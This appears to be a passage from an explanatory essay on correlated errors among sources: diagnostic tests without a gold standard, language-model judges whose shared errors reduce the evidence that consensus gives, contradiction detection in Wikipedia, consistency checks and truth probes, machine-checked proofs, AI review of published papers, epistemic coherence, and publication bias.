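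One of the data sets they analysed, according to R Documentation's *dentistry*, contains five dentists' readings of X-rays for early tooth decay. The dentists might make the same mistakes for at least two reasons. Each X-ray might have some quality, such as a shadow, that pushes all five towards the same answer. Statisticians represent this with a *random effect*, a hidden number for each case that affects every reading of it. Alternatively, some X-rays might be so clear that nobody misreads them, while the dentists err independently on the rest, which is called a *finite mixture*. Both produce more unanimous readings than if the dentists erred independently on every X-ray, so they are hard to tell apart, but they can imply different accuracies for the dentists.

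Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, fitted both models, and one that assumes independence, to tests for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Each of 258 Ugandan children had five test results, and nobody knew which children were really infected. The table shows some of the estimates:

| Assumed errors | Children infected | Infections the first stool test finds | Uninfected children the urine test clears |
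|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 47% | 79% | 80% |
| Random effect | 48% | 79% | 81% |
| Finite mixture | 52% | 73% | 88% |

A test of fit did not reject any of the three models at the 5% level. Yet the share of uninfected children who test positive on the urine test is 20% under one model and 12% under another, a difference that could matter a good deal to a health service deciding whom to treat.

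Agreement between the models is weak evidence that they are right. In simulations where 8% of 250 people were infected and a random effect linked the errors of five tests, Koukounari and colleagues found that the three models could agree and all be wrong. Even the random-effects model, which had the right form, estimated the infection rate at 12.3% in one simulated sample and 37.5% in another.

Knowing the true status of some people helped more than using a better model. When a perfect test was given to 20% of the people, the estimates improved greatly, although in the small samples the estimated share of infections that a test finds could still be off by up to 10 percentage points. An error of that size is unsurprising, since only about four of the fifty people checked would have been infected. NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* reports a similar result from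 Albert and Dodd's own follow-up, in which the form they assumed for the errors made little difference when they had true answers for a small percentage of cases.

### How many independent sources is a panel of models worth?

Shared errors are easy to measure in language models, because researchers can ask hundreds of them the same questions and check their answers against a key. These errors matter to developers, who often use agreement between models as evidence that an answer is right.

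Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a question they both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the models agreed 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, from a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

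Models from the same company, or built on the same base architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models from Google and Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Overlapping training text may be one cause of this agreement, but these comparisons cannot separate its effect from the effects of other things the models share.

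A standard formula converts correlation into an effective number of sources. If k errors each have variance v, and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance v × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent errors has variance v/n. The two are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

As k grows, n approaches 1/r. If r is 0.2, a thousand sources are equivalent to about five independent ones, and adding more cannot raise n above five. The formula describes only scatter, not any constant offset that all the sources share.

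*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Each model labelled pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding similar models could never raise this number above about 2.6.

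A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli calculates that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently. All nine gave the same label to 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes, including Dawid and Skene's model, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

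Some of these errors may be defensible readings. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and if the 100 people split 51 to 49, a judge who sides with the 49 counts as wrong. Disagreement among people explained only 7% of the gap, or 13.5% when the pairs were divided more finely, so it is probably not the main reason for the gap.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges that choose the better of two responses. The judges were five small open-weight models, each used with two styles of prompt. On 1,133 pairs of responses, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206, so the ten judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

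They also tested three of the strongest models of 2026, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs. These judges were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the strong models' errors and the weak models' errors was just 0.07. A mixed panel of six strong models and five weak ones was therefore equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six strong ones alone. Yet because the weak models made many more mistakes, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok.

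Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of the 0.56 figure. Suppose three judges each err independently on 5% of pairs, and 3% of the reference answers are wrong. When the key is wrong, judges who answer correctly are marked wrong, so the judges usually appear to err together. They will appear to be 92% accurate, with a correlation of 0.33 between their errors, even though their actual errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the reference answers and found that the correlation hardly moved, but they report this for the ten weak judges, who are wrong so often that a few bad labels make little difference. The same check on the strong judges would be more informative.

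### Why consensus can still work

Other evidence from 2026 seems to point the opposite way. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, took twelve candidate solutions to each problem from one model and compared ways of choosing among them. One was to take the model's most common answer, and another was to have a model score the candidates. The third had four models from different families solve the problem separately, then chose the answer most of them gave. The percentages of problems solved on four of the seven benchmarks were:

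| Benchmark | Most common answer from one model | Model scoring the candidates | Cross-model consensus | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |

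Consensus scored highest on all seven benchmarks, though on GPQA its lead over the most common answer could be due to chance. The gain on AIME was large but came from only 30 problems.

These models' errors were correlated across families, with an average correlation of 0.47, higher than among Kohli's judges. That number measures only whether models fail on the same problems, but a majority vote also depends on whether they give the same wrong answer. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so four models that all get it wrong can easily give four different answers, and their disagreement is a sign of error. There is no such sign when they all get a yes/no question wrong, because they must all give the same answer.

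Liu builds both possibilities into a formula for the *shared-error floor*, the share of problems on which all the models give the same wrong answer. Let A be their average accuracy, r the correlation between their errors and M the number of models. Let s be the probability that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer. With k = 1/r − 1, the chance that all M models are wrong is

W = [(1 − A)k / k] × [((1 − A)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − A)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)]

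and the floor is sᴹ × W.

If four models are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, then k is 1 and W is 0.3 × (1.3/2) × (2.3/3) × (3.3/4), or about 12%. If their errors were independent, W would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. On yes/no questions s is 1, so all four models agree on the wrong answer 12% of the time. If wrong answers are spread out and s is only 0.2, this happens on about one problem in 5,000. Agreement among the same models, with the same correlation, can therefore be almost worthless or almost conclusive, depending on the kind of question.

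This explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies. Hossain's judges chose between two responses and Kohli's among three labels, so judges that were wrong about the same item had little opportunity to disagree. The studies also differ in that Kohli compared a panel with its best member, while Liu compared one with repeated answers from a single model. Liu notes that when the models differ greatly in strength, consensus also fails to beat the best member, although it is hard to identify that member without an answer key.

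The measured floor was zero on both years of AIME, 0.4% on MATH-500 (another mathematics benchmark), 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. Zero failures in 60 AIME problems is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. Requiring stronger agreement can't raise those last two figures, because the models already agree completely.

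Liu attributes the high floor on MMLU-Pro to its multiple-choice format, which forces wrong answers to coincide, but the format can explain only part of it. The questions have up to ten options, and when there are ten, four models picking at random among the nine wrong ones would all agree only once in 729 times. Either the models tend to pick the same wrong options or the answer key has mistakes. On GPQA, Liu found that the models had applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting a quantity in the unit textbooks usually use when the question required another. They could well have picked up such a habit from the text they had all learned from.

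### Anchors that share the bias

Anchors, which are trusted answers, can provide information that the votes don't. Developers can use them to measure each source's accuracy, which gives a and b for Chen and colleagues' bounds, and to see which sources make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to choose the voting method as well. When they tried this on eight sets of factual claims, with 100 human-labelled examples each, the procedure selected a plain majority vote every time.

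These conclusions depend on whether the anchor shares the sources' errors. If the anchor makes mistakes that the sources don't, it can make good sources look worse and more alike than they are, as in the answer-key calculation. If it makes the same mistakes as the sources, it makes them look better than they are.

Kim and colleagues observed that shared errors inflated scores when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Suppose the grading model is right on 80% of questions and another model on 60%. Both are right on 55% and both wrong on 15%, and when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time. The grader then marks 55% + 0.6 × 15% = 64% of the other model's answers as correct, which is 4 points too high. In the Helm data, graders tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate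 models, because a grader marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, examines whether an anchor's contamination by the judges' shared error can be measured. The model resembles the algebra for corpus-wide bias, except that the shared error varies from item to item. A judge's score is t + c + e, where t is the item's true quality, c is an error common to all the judges, and e is the judge's own error. An anchor's score is t + λc + u, where u is the anchor's own error and λ is the fraction of the common error that it shares, which is 0 for a clean anchor.

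Suppose quality, t, has variance 1 and the judges' shared error, c, has variance 0.8. The covariance between two judges is then 1.8, the sum of the two variances. The covariance between a judge and a clean anchor is 1, and subtracting this from 1.8 gives the variance of the shared error, 0.8. But if the anchor has half the shared error (λ = 0.5), its covariance with a judge is 1.4. Someone who believed the anchor was clean would then estimate the variance of the shared error as 0.4, half its real size. If the anchor has all of the shared error (λ = 1), the covariance is 1.8 and the estimate is zero.

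Two imperfect anchors can be enough to correct this. Let K be the covariance between two judges, M₁ and M₂ the covariances between a judge and each anchor, and P the covariance between the anchors. Then

variance of t = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

If the first anchor shares half of the common error and the second shares a quarter, K is 1.8, M₁ is 1.4, M₂ is 1.2 and P is 1.1. The formula gives 0.30/0.30 = 1, which is correct even though both anchors contain some of that error. If either anchor shares all of it, the formula gives 0/0.

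The formula also assumes that the judges and anchors have no other errors in common, and no real data has yet met its conditions. Sunkavalli tested one panel of human raters and one of models from six providers, and both failed a preliminary check for whether the method applied. Even that check can't detect an error that affects all the judges and all the anchors equally, because such an error has the same effect on every covariance as true quality does. The formula would therefore include the error in its estimate of quality. For example, if examiners wrote an answer key from the same textbooks that the models had learned from, an answer that repeated a textbook mistake would be scored as correct.

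## What do contradictions inside a corpus reveal?

Recognising a contradiction in a corpus doesn't require an answer key, which could share the corpus's mistakes. If one article gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened and another gives 1932, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the two have in common. Regnault rejected mercury thermometers on the same grounds, because their readings disagreed with one another.

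Either year may be wrong, or both, and the contradiction does not show which. Counting the sources on each side gives only a minimum number of errors. Suppose seven atlases put a mountain's height at 2,450 metres and three put it at 2,400. At most one figure is right, so at least three atlases are wrong. Seven are wrong if the true height is 2,400 metres, and all ten are wrong if it is 2,420.

The minimum number of errors equals the number of atlases outside the largest group that agrees, so once most atlases share an error, the minimum falls as the error spreads. If nine of the ten atlases repeat the wrong height, the minimum is one, and the only correct atlas looks like the mistaken one. If all ten repeat it, the minimum is zero.

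An error that every source repeats can still conflict with something else in the corpus, as the lengths of the two boards showed. Finding that conflict took calculation, whereas finding two dates for the same event mostly takes searching.

### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built CLAIRE, a system that does this searching. It starts from a single short statement that can be checked on its own, such as one giving the date of a battle. A language model searches Wikipedia for related passages and uses what it finds to choose the next search. It can also get help telling apart people with the same name, or an explanation of a technical term. CLAIRE then scores the statement between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that something else in Wikipedia contradicts it.

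Semnani and colleagues randomly sampled 700 statements from the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed 23 as real contradictions, so nearly half the flags were false alarms. The confirmed cases are 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. Across the whole encyclopedia, that interval would correspond to 38 million to 122 million statements. The true rate may be higher, because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

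Many statements that conflict with another statement may still be true. For example, one table dates the creation of the title Duke of Châtellerault to 1492, 23 years before François de Bourbon-Montpensier received it in 1515. He was born in 1492, so an editor may have copied his birth year by mistake. The conflict alone gives no reason to prefer 1515, but having a plausible explanation for the 1492 date does.

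In a larger set of 331 confirmed contradictions, 55% involved numbers, and many of those were off by one. Contradictions were about three times as common in history articles as in mathematics articles. This may mean the mathematics articles are more accurate, but their rate could also be lower if fewer of them overlap with other articles that could contradict them.

Without human help, CLAIRE was only moderately accurate. Given one contradicted statement and one consistent statement, it gave the contradicted one the higher inconsistency score about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models would probably do better. Many false alarms came from missing context. CLAIRE confused people who shared a name, treated rounded figures as conflicts and compared facts about different times.

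Contradictions in a corpus can also get into the tests that researchers build from it. FEVEROUS is a set of claims labelled by whether Wikipedia supports them. Semnani and colleagues found that other parts of Wikipedia contradicted 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported, so those labels depended on which article the annotators had read.

### The consistency floor

Encyclopedia writers don't plan which statements will overlap, but researchers can create overlap in a language model's answers by asking about a claim and then about its opposite. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses these paired questions, with no answer key, to find errors that two models share.

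One method pairs each claim with a complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, it pairs "61 is less than 72" with "61 is greater than 72." Two models judge each claim separately. If a model accepts both claims in a pair, it must be wrong about one, and we can tell this without doing the arithmetic. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the *consistency floor*, because the true rate of shared errors can't be lower.

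It can be higher, because a model can also accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a flip. Shared errors therefore divide into three groups:

shared errors = both models accept both claims + one accepts both and the other flips + both flip

Only the first group can be recognised without knowing which claims are true. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, a shared error rate of 10%. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. The other four shared errors look the same as agreement on the truth.

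The verdicts also set an upper limit on the shared-error rate, but it is too high to be very useful. Suppose that in 90 of the other 94 pairs there is exactly one claim that both models accept, and in the remaining four there is none. We know that four of those 90 claims are false, but someone who had only the verdicts could not rule out that all 90 are, so the shared-error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts cannot narrow such a range without further assumptions.

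They tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Besides the models' yes/no answers, they used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe compares the average activity for true and false claims, and a logistic probe fits a dividing line between the two groups. The table shows the percentage of shared errors that the floor certified on four sets of claims.

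| Claims | Models' answers | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry of Truth (simple facts) | 98 | 77 | 48 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 71 | 21 | 39 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 74 | 5 | 37 |
| IMDB (whether a film review is positive) | 85 | 34 | 37 |

The first column overstates how well the check works, because the models said yes too often and so accepted both claims in many pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues raised the threshold for counting an answer as yes, so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did, the floor accounted for between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. With this correction, on the last three sets of claims, typically between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, but the floor alone showed only that at least 2% to 11% was false.

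Using probes instead of answers reduced shared errors from 13.3% of false claims to 9.1%, because the probes were more accurate. Pairing models from different families changed that rate by less than a percentage point, although it made their errors less correlated.

The check works worst on models that answer consistently. The probes in the table had been trained on both claims of each pair, which taught them to accept one and reject the other, so their remaining errors were more often flips. Training a model to avoid contradicting itself could have the same effect, lowering the floor without making the model more accurate.

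A corpus-wide bias is likely to produce flips too. A model that has read many times that lightning never strikes the same place twice will probably accept that false claim and reject its complement, because it has learned one consistent answer. The models in this experiment answered with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Models that reason first may contradict themselves less often, which would make a low floor harder to interpret.

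The guarantee also requires that exactly one claim in each pair is true. "The king of France is bald" and "The king of France is not bald" would be a bad pair, since France has no king. A developer who had a model write thousands of complements would need to check for such cases.

### Looking for truth inside a model

Researchers once hoped that consistency could do more than expose errors. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used it to look for a model's knowledge of what is true, without telling the probe any correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. A probe reads the model's internal activity for each statement and gives it a probability of being true, p₊ for the yes version and p₋ for the no version. Training adjusts the probe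 to minimise

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always output 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term penalises uncertain answers. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

A probe that labels every true statement false and every false statement true can score as well as one that labels them all correctly. The almanacs allowed the same two opposite solutions, and in both cases choosing between them requires outside knowledge.

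A more serious objection is that many features other than truth satisfy the formula (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*). Any property that divides questions into two groups can do so, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If the probe answers p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for even questions and the reverse for odd ones, both terms are zero for every question, although the probe's answers have nothing to do with truth. In practice, the probe tends to find whatever feature is most prominent in the model's activity. When Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a fictional character called Alice to the prompts, the probes often predicted Alice's opinion.

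*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove such distractions by grouping similar activity and adjusting each group separately before training the probe. This helps when the distracting feature separates the groups, but the prominent feature that remains may not be truth. By 2026, Gorbett and colleagues were using probes trained on labelled claims for their main results and contrast-consistent search only as an additional baseline.

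Even a perfect version of the method would find only what the model treats as true, including any false beliefs it had learned from its corpus.

### Calculation and proof

For some claims, a model can work out the answer instead of comparing what people have written. In 1769 the mathematician Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that fewer than five fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. Nearly two centuries later, in 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published a counterexample that they had found by computer:

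27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides of the equation 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ equal 61,917,364,224. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying and adding, and it would refute Euler's sum of powers conjecture even if every book in the corpus endorsed the conjecture. When two dates conflict, the conflict alone doesn't show which is wrong, but here the calculation shows that the conjecture is.

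Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, argues that AI is so useful for checking mathematics because certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks, while checking a specific counterexample may take minutes. Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It reported mistakes in five, and all five reports were correct. One mistake was in a proof that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written, although the theorem itself still seemed to hold.

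A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that the models had learned from the same flawed literature. They may well miss mistakes for that reason, but their training doesn't affect whether a counterexample they find is correct.

When there is no counterexample, a proof can settle the matter. Proof assistants such as Lean accept a theorem only if every step follows from a few axioms. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The author had submitted what seemed to be a proof, then rewrote the argument in Lean on a reviewer's advice. Lean accepted much of it, but the last step depended on a claim that the manuscript had not addressed. Lean could confirm only that the theorem holds if that claim does.

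Computer checking can also find mistakes that language models miss when reading. *M2F* (2026) describes a test problem whose formal statement was inconsistent. GPT-5.2 Pro and other leading models missed the inconsistency, but a system that repeatedly ran its attempted proofs through a checker found it, and experts confirmed it.

A proof assistant checks the formal statement, which may not match the original text. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports on theorems from 50 papers that mathematicians had translated into Lean and reviewed. AI models then audited the translations and found no mathematically significant problems in 32 cases. In 7, the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. In the other 11, the translation was wrong. A mismatch between paper and translation is therefore another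 contradiction in which either side may be wrong. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which describes a large-scale project to translate mathematical literature into Lean, also separates defects in the source from incorrect translations.

Careless translation can make the checking worthless. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes Meta's announcement that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified entries. A member of the Lean community then reported that none of the statements from one of the books was accurate. Lean had correctly verified the translated statements, but they didn't match the ones in the book.

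Outside mathematics, a calculation is only as accurate as the measurements it uses. Millikan's value for the electron's charge was wrong because he used an incorrect value for the viscosity of air.

### Errors in published papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated figures. GPT-5 reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, most of them minor. Experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, so about 17% were false alarms. To estimate how many mistakes GPT-5 missed, the researchers planted 90 in copies of their own papers, and it found 60%.

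GPT-5 found one error by comparing a paper with the rest of its training text. The paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs, but the real figure was about 0.3 million. GPT-5 had no search tool, so it must have learned the correct size during training. A model can correct one document in a corpus this way when most of the others are right. If most had repeated the figure of 30 million, the same comparison could have led GPT-5 to flag a paper that gave the correct size.

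Other researchers have looked for counterexamples to theorems. According to Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol reported major errors in about 6% of 656 mathematics papers posted between January 2025 and July 2026, but in only 1.5% (two) of 137 papers from August and September 2026. One likely explanation is that more authors had already checked their drafts with AI. Another is that AI had helped write some of the newer papers, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments. If so, part of the drop would reflect errors that AI both makes and fails to detect.

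Estimates of the false-alarm rate vary widely. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. On copies without planted errors, the false-positive rate was below 10% for most systems, and reports of mathematical mistakes were the main source of false alarms. All five mistakes reported to Castillo-Ramirez were real, but five reports are too few to rule out a high false-alarm rate. Even at a rate of 45%, all five would be correct about one time in twenty.

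*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes a much less successful project, which used Claude Opus 5.5 to produce a list of 872 alleged major errors in astrophysics papers. Durrett writes that many were the AI's own mistakes and that experts quickly spotted them. The first item on the list concerned a paper's statement that its simulations matched observations. An astronomer judged this wording perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and said the proposed correction relied too heavily on a calibration that the field generally avoids. The experts examined only a few of the 872 claims, so their reviews don't provide an overall false-alarm rate. But the example shows that a checker can make mistakes when it moves from arithmetic to judgments of emphasis, which no calculation can settle.

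Some apparent false alarms may point to real errors that nobody has recorded. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests checkers on papers whose authors later corrected a mistake. If a checker finds a second, unknown mistake in such a paper, that finding counts as a false alarm, so the measured false-alarm rate is an upper limit on the true rate.

Zubeldia and colleagues also found that calculation helps most when a model can't do the work unaided. With the same detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 55% of the planted mathematical errors in astrophysics papers by reading alone and 71% when it could run code and look things up. GPT-5.5 caught 76% without tools.

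In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI checkers on economics papers with one known error each. The best models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and 99% by July 2026. The models did worse when a paper contained several errors, and their confidence scores were still too unreliable to show when a person should recheck the result.

A deletion is harder to find than a false statement. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had created the other seven by removing information, which often leaves no contradiction in the text. The experiment did not measure false alarms.

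### When agreement supports truth

Suppose a search for contradictions finds none. Philosophers have asked whether coherence, or how well the claims in a body of testimony fit together, is a reason to believe them. In 1946 C. I. Lewis argued that even unreliable witnesses can make a story very probable if they tell it independently.

Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime. Two witnesses each have a 50% chance of naming the culprit, and otherwise name one of the other nine at random. A witness is therefore nine times as likely to name a particular suspect if that suspect is guilty as if they are innocent. The first accusation raises the odds that the accused is guilty from 1:9 to 1:1. If the second witness independently names the same person, the odds rise to 9:1, a probability of 90%.

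If the second witness just repeats what the first one said, the probability stays at 50%. If both witnesses pick at random from all ten, it stays at 10%, even though they agree. Agreement therefore raises the probability only if each witness has some credibility and the second does not just repeat the first.

Lewis's witnesses give identical reports, but the documents in a corpus mostly make different claims that fit together more or less well. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, studied whether better fit makes such claims more likely to be true. Suppose three independent witnesses report one claim each. Let a₀ be the probability, before anyone has testified, that all three claims are true, and let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the probabilities that one, two or three are false. Let x be the chance that a witness reports a claim if it is false, divided by the chance if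 it is true, so that a smaller x means a more reliable witness. Each false claim multiplies the probability of getting these reports by x, and so

P(all true, given the reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Here are two stories that are equally probable beforehand:

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | Probability all true if x = 0.1 | If x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% | 76% | 30% |
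| Story B | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 79% | 28% |

The claims in story A are all true or all false 60% of the time, compared with 20% for story B. Story B ends up more probable when the witnesses are reliable (x = 0.1), and story A when they are less reliable (x = 0.5). So whichever story we call more coherent, it is the less probable one at one of these values of x. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that no measure of coherence based only on how probable the claims are beforehand can always give the higher score to the story that is more likely to be true.

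Erik Olsson (2005) proves a similar result in *Against Coherence* for witnesses whose reliability is uncertain. Even when the witnesses are independent and each has some credibility, no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent story is more probable, other things being equal. The differences in the table are small, so coherence could still be a useful rule of thumb. But both theorems assume independence, and sources that share errors are not independent.

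### Why a source cannot certify itself

A model might try to establish that its corpus is reliable by checking the corpus's past record. Jonathan Vogel (2000), in *Reliabilism Leveled*, shows what is wrong with this if the record comes from the corpus itself. In his example, a driver called Roxanne trusts her petrol gauge without ever having tested it. When the gauge reads full, she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

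Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel used it to criticise reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If Roxanne's gauge happens to work, every step of her reasoning seems to meet that standard, yet she has learned nothing about the gauge. Stewart Cohen's *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) argues that the problem affects any theory that lets a source provide knowledge before we know that it is reliable. The same reasoning would let someone confirm that their colour vision is reliable by looking at coloured cards and noting that each one is the colour it appears to be.

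One diagnosis is that Roxanne's test could never have had a bad result. A gauge stuck on full would get the same perfect score as an accurate one, so the score can't be used to tell them apart. Scientists who corrected a gas thermometer with its own readings had a better test, because thermometers filled with different gases might not have converged on the same temperature.

Some tests of AI are partly circular in this way. Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical, which checks equations with computer algebra. They then used Skepthical's mathematics module to decide which reports of mathematical mistakes were false alarms. Computer algebra is useful evidence about whether an equation is correct, but if the module tends to misread a certain kind of equation, it could make the same mistake when reviewing a paper and when judging the review.

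Searching a corpus for contradictions is a test it can fail, but the test detects only some kinds of error. Suppose an accurate reference work has a 95% chance of passing and a carelessly written one has a 40% chance. A pass is then about 2.4 times as likely if the work is accurate as if it is careless. But a work whose authors all carefully followed the same faulty survey would also have about a 95% chance of passing, so a pass gives no reason to think the survey was right.

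## Can published results show that other results are missing?

A set of papers can be free of contradictions and still mislead, because experiments that found nothing often go unpublished. Publication bias is the tendency of researchers and journals to publish some results more readily than others, usually statistically significant ones in the expected direction. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome.

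Missing reports are usually hard to detect from a corpus alone. Publication bias is a partial exception, because it distorts the published results of small studies more than those of large ones.

### Why small published studies exaggerate

Suppose a treatment raises people's test scores by 0.2 standard deviations. Many laboratories each test it on 100 people, treating half, so each laboratory's estimate has a standard error of about 0.2. By the usual convention, a result is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so a positive result must be above 0.39. The true effect is only one standard error above zero, so only 17% of the laboratories will get a significant positive result. If journals publish only those, every published estimate is at least 0.39, and their average is 0.50.

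The same calculation for other sizes of study gives:

| People per study | Standard error | Share published | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | 7% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 98% | 0.20 |

Another thousand published studies of 100 people each would still have an average effect of 0.50. But a reader who had studies of several sizes could notice that the effect is smaller in larger studies.

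### Funnel plots and Egger's regression

A funnel plot shows each study's estimated effect against its standard error. If nothing is missing, the large studies cluster near the truth and the small ones scatter evenly on both sides, which makes a symmetrical funnel. Selection removes small studies with low or negative estimates, so one side of the funnel is thin. Egger's regression tests for this by fitting a line that gives more weight to the more precise studies:

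estimated effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

A slope b₁ clearly different from zero means the funnel is lopsided. The intercept b₀ is the effect the line predicts for an infinitely large study, and PET uses it as the corrected estimate. PEESE does the same but replaces the standard error with its square.

PET works well when there is no real effect. Then the average significant positive result is 2.34 standard errors above zero whatever the study's size, so the published averages lie on a straight line through zero. If the effect is real, most large studies get published anyway, and the averages level off near the true effect. With equal numbers of published studies of the four sizes in the table, PET gives 0.10, half the true effect, and PEESE gives 0.20. *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual combination, PET-PEESE, which switches to PEESE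 if PET's estimate differs significantly from zero.

Egger's test assumes that the size of a study is unrelated to the effect it is measuring. But researchers who expect a large effect may recruit fewer people, and small studies may treat their participants more intensively. Either way, the small studies would correctly report larger effects, and the funnel plot would be lopsided even if no results were missing.

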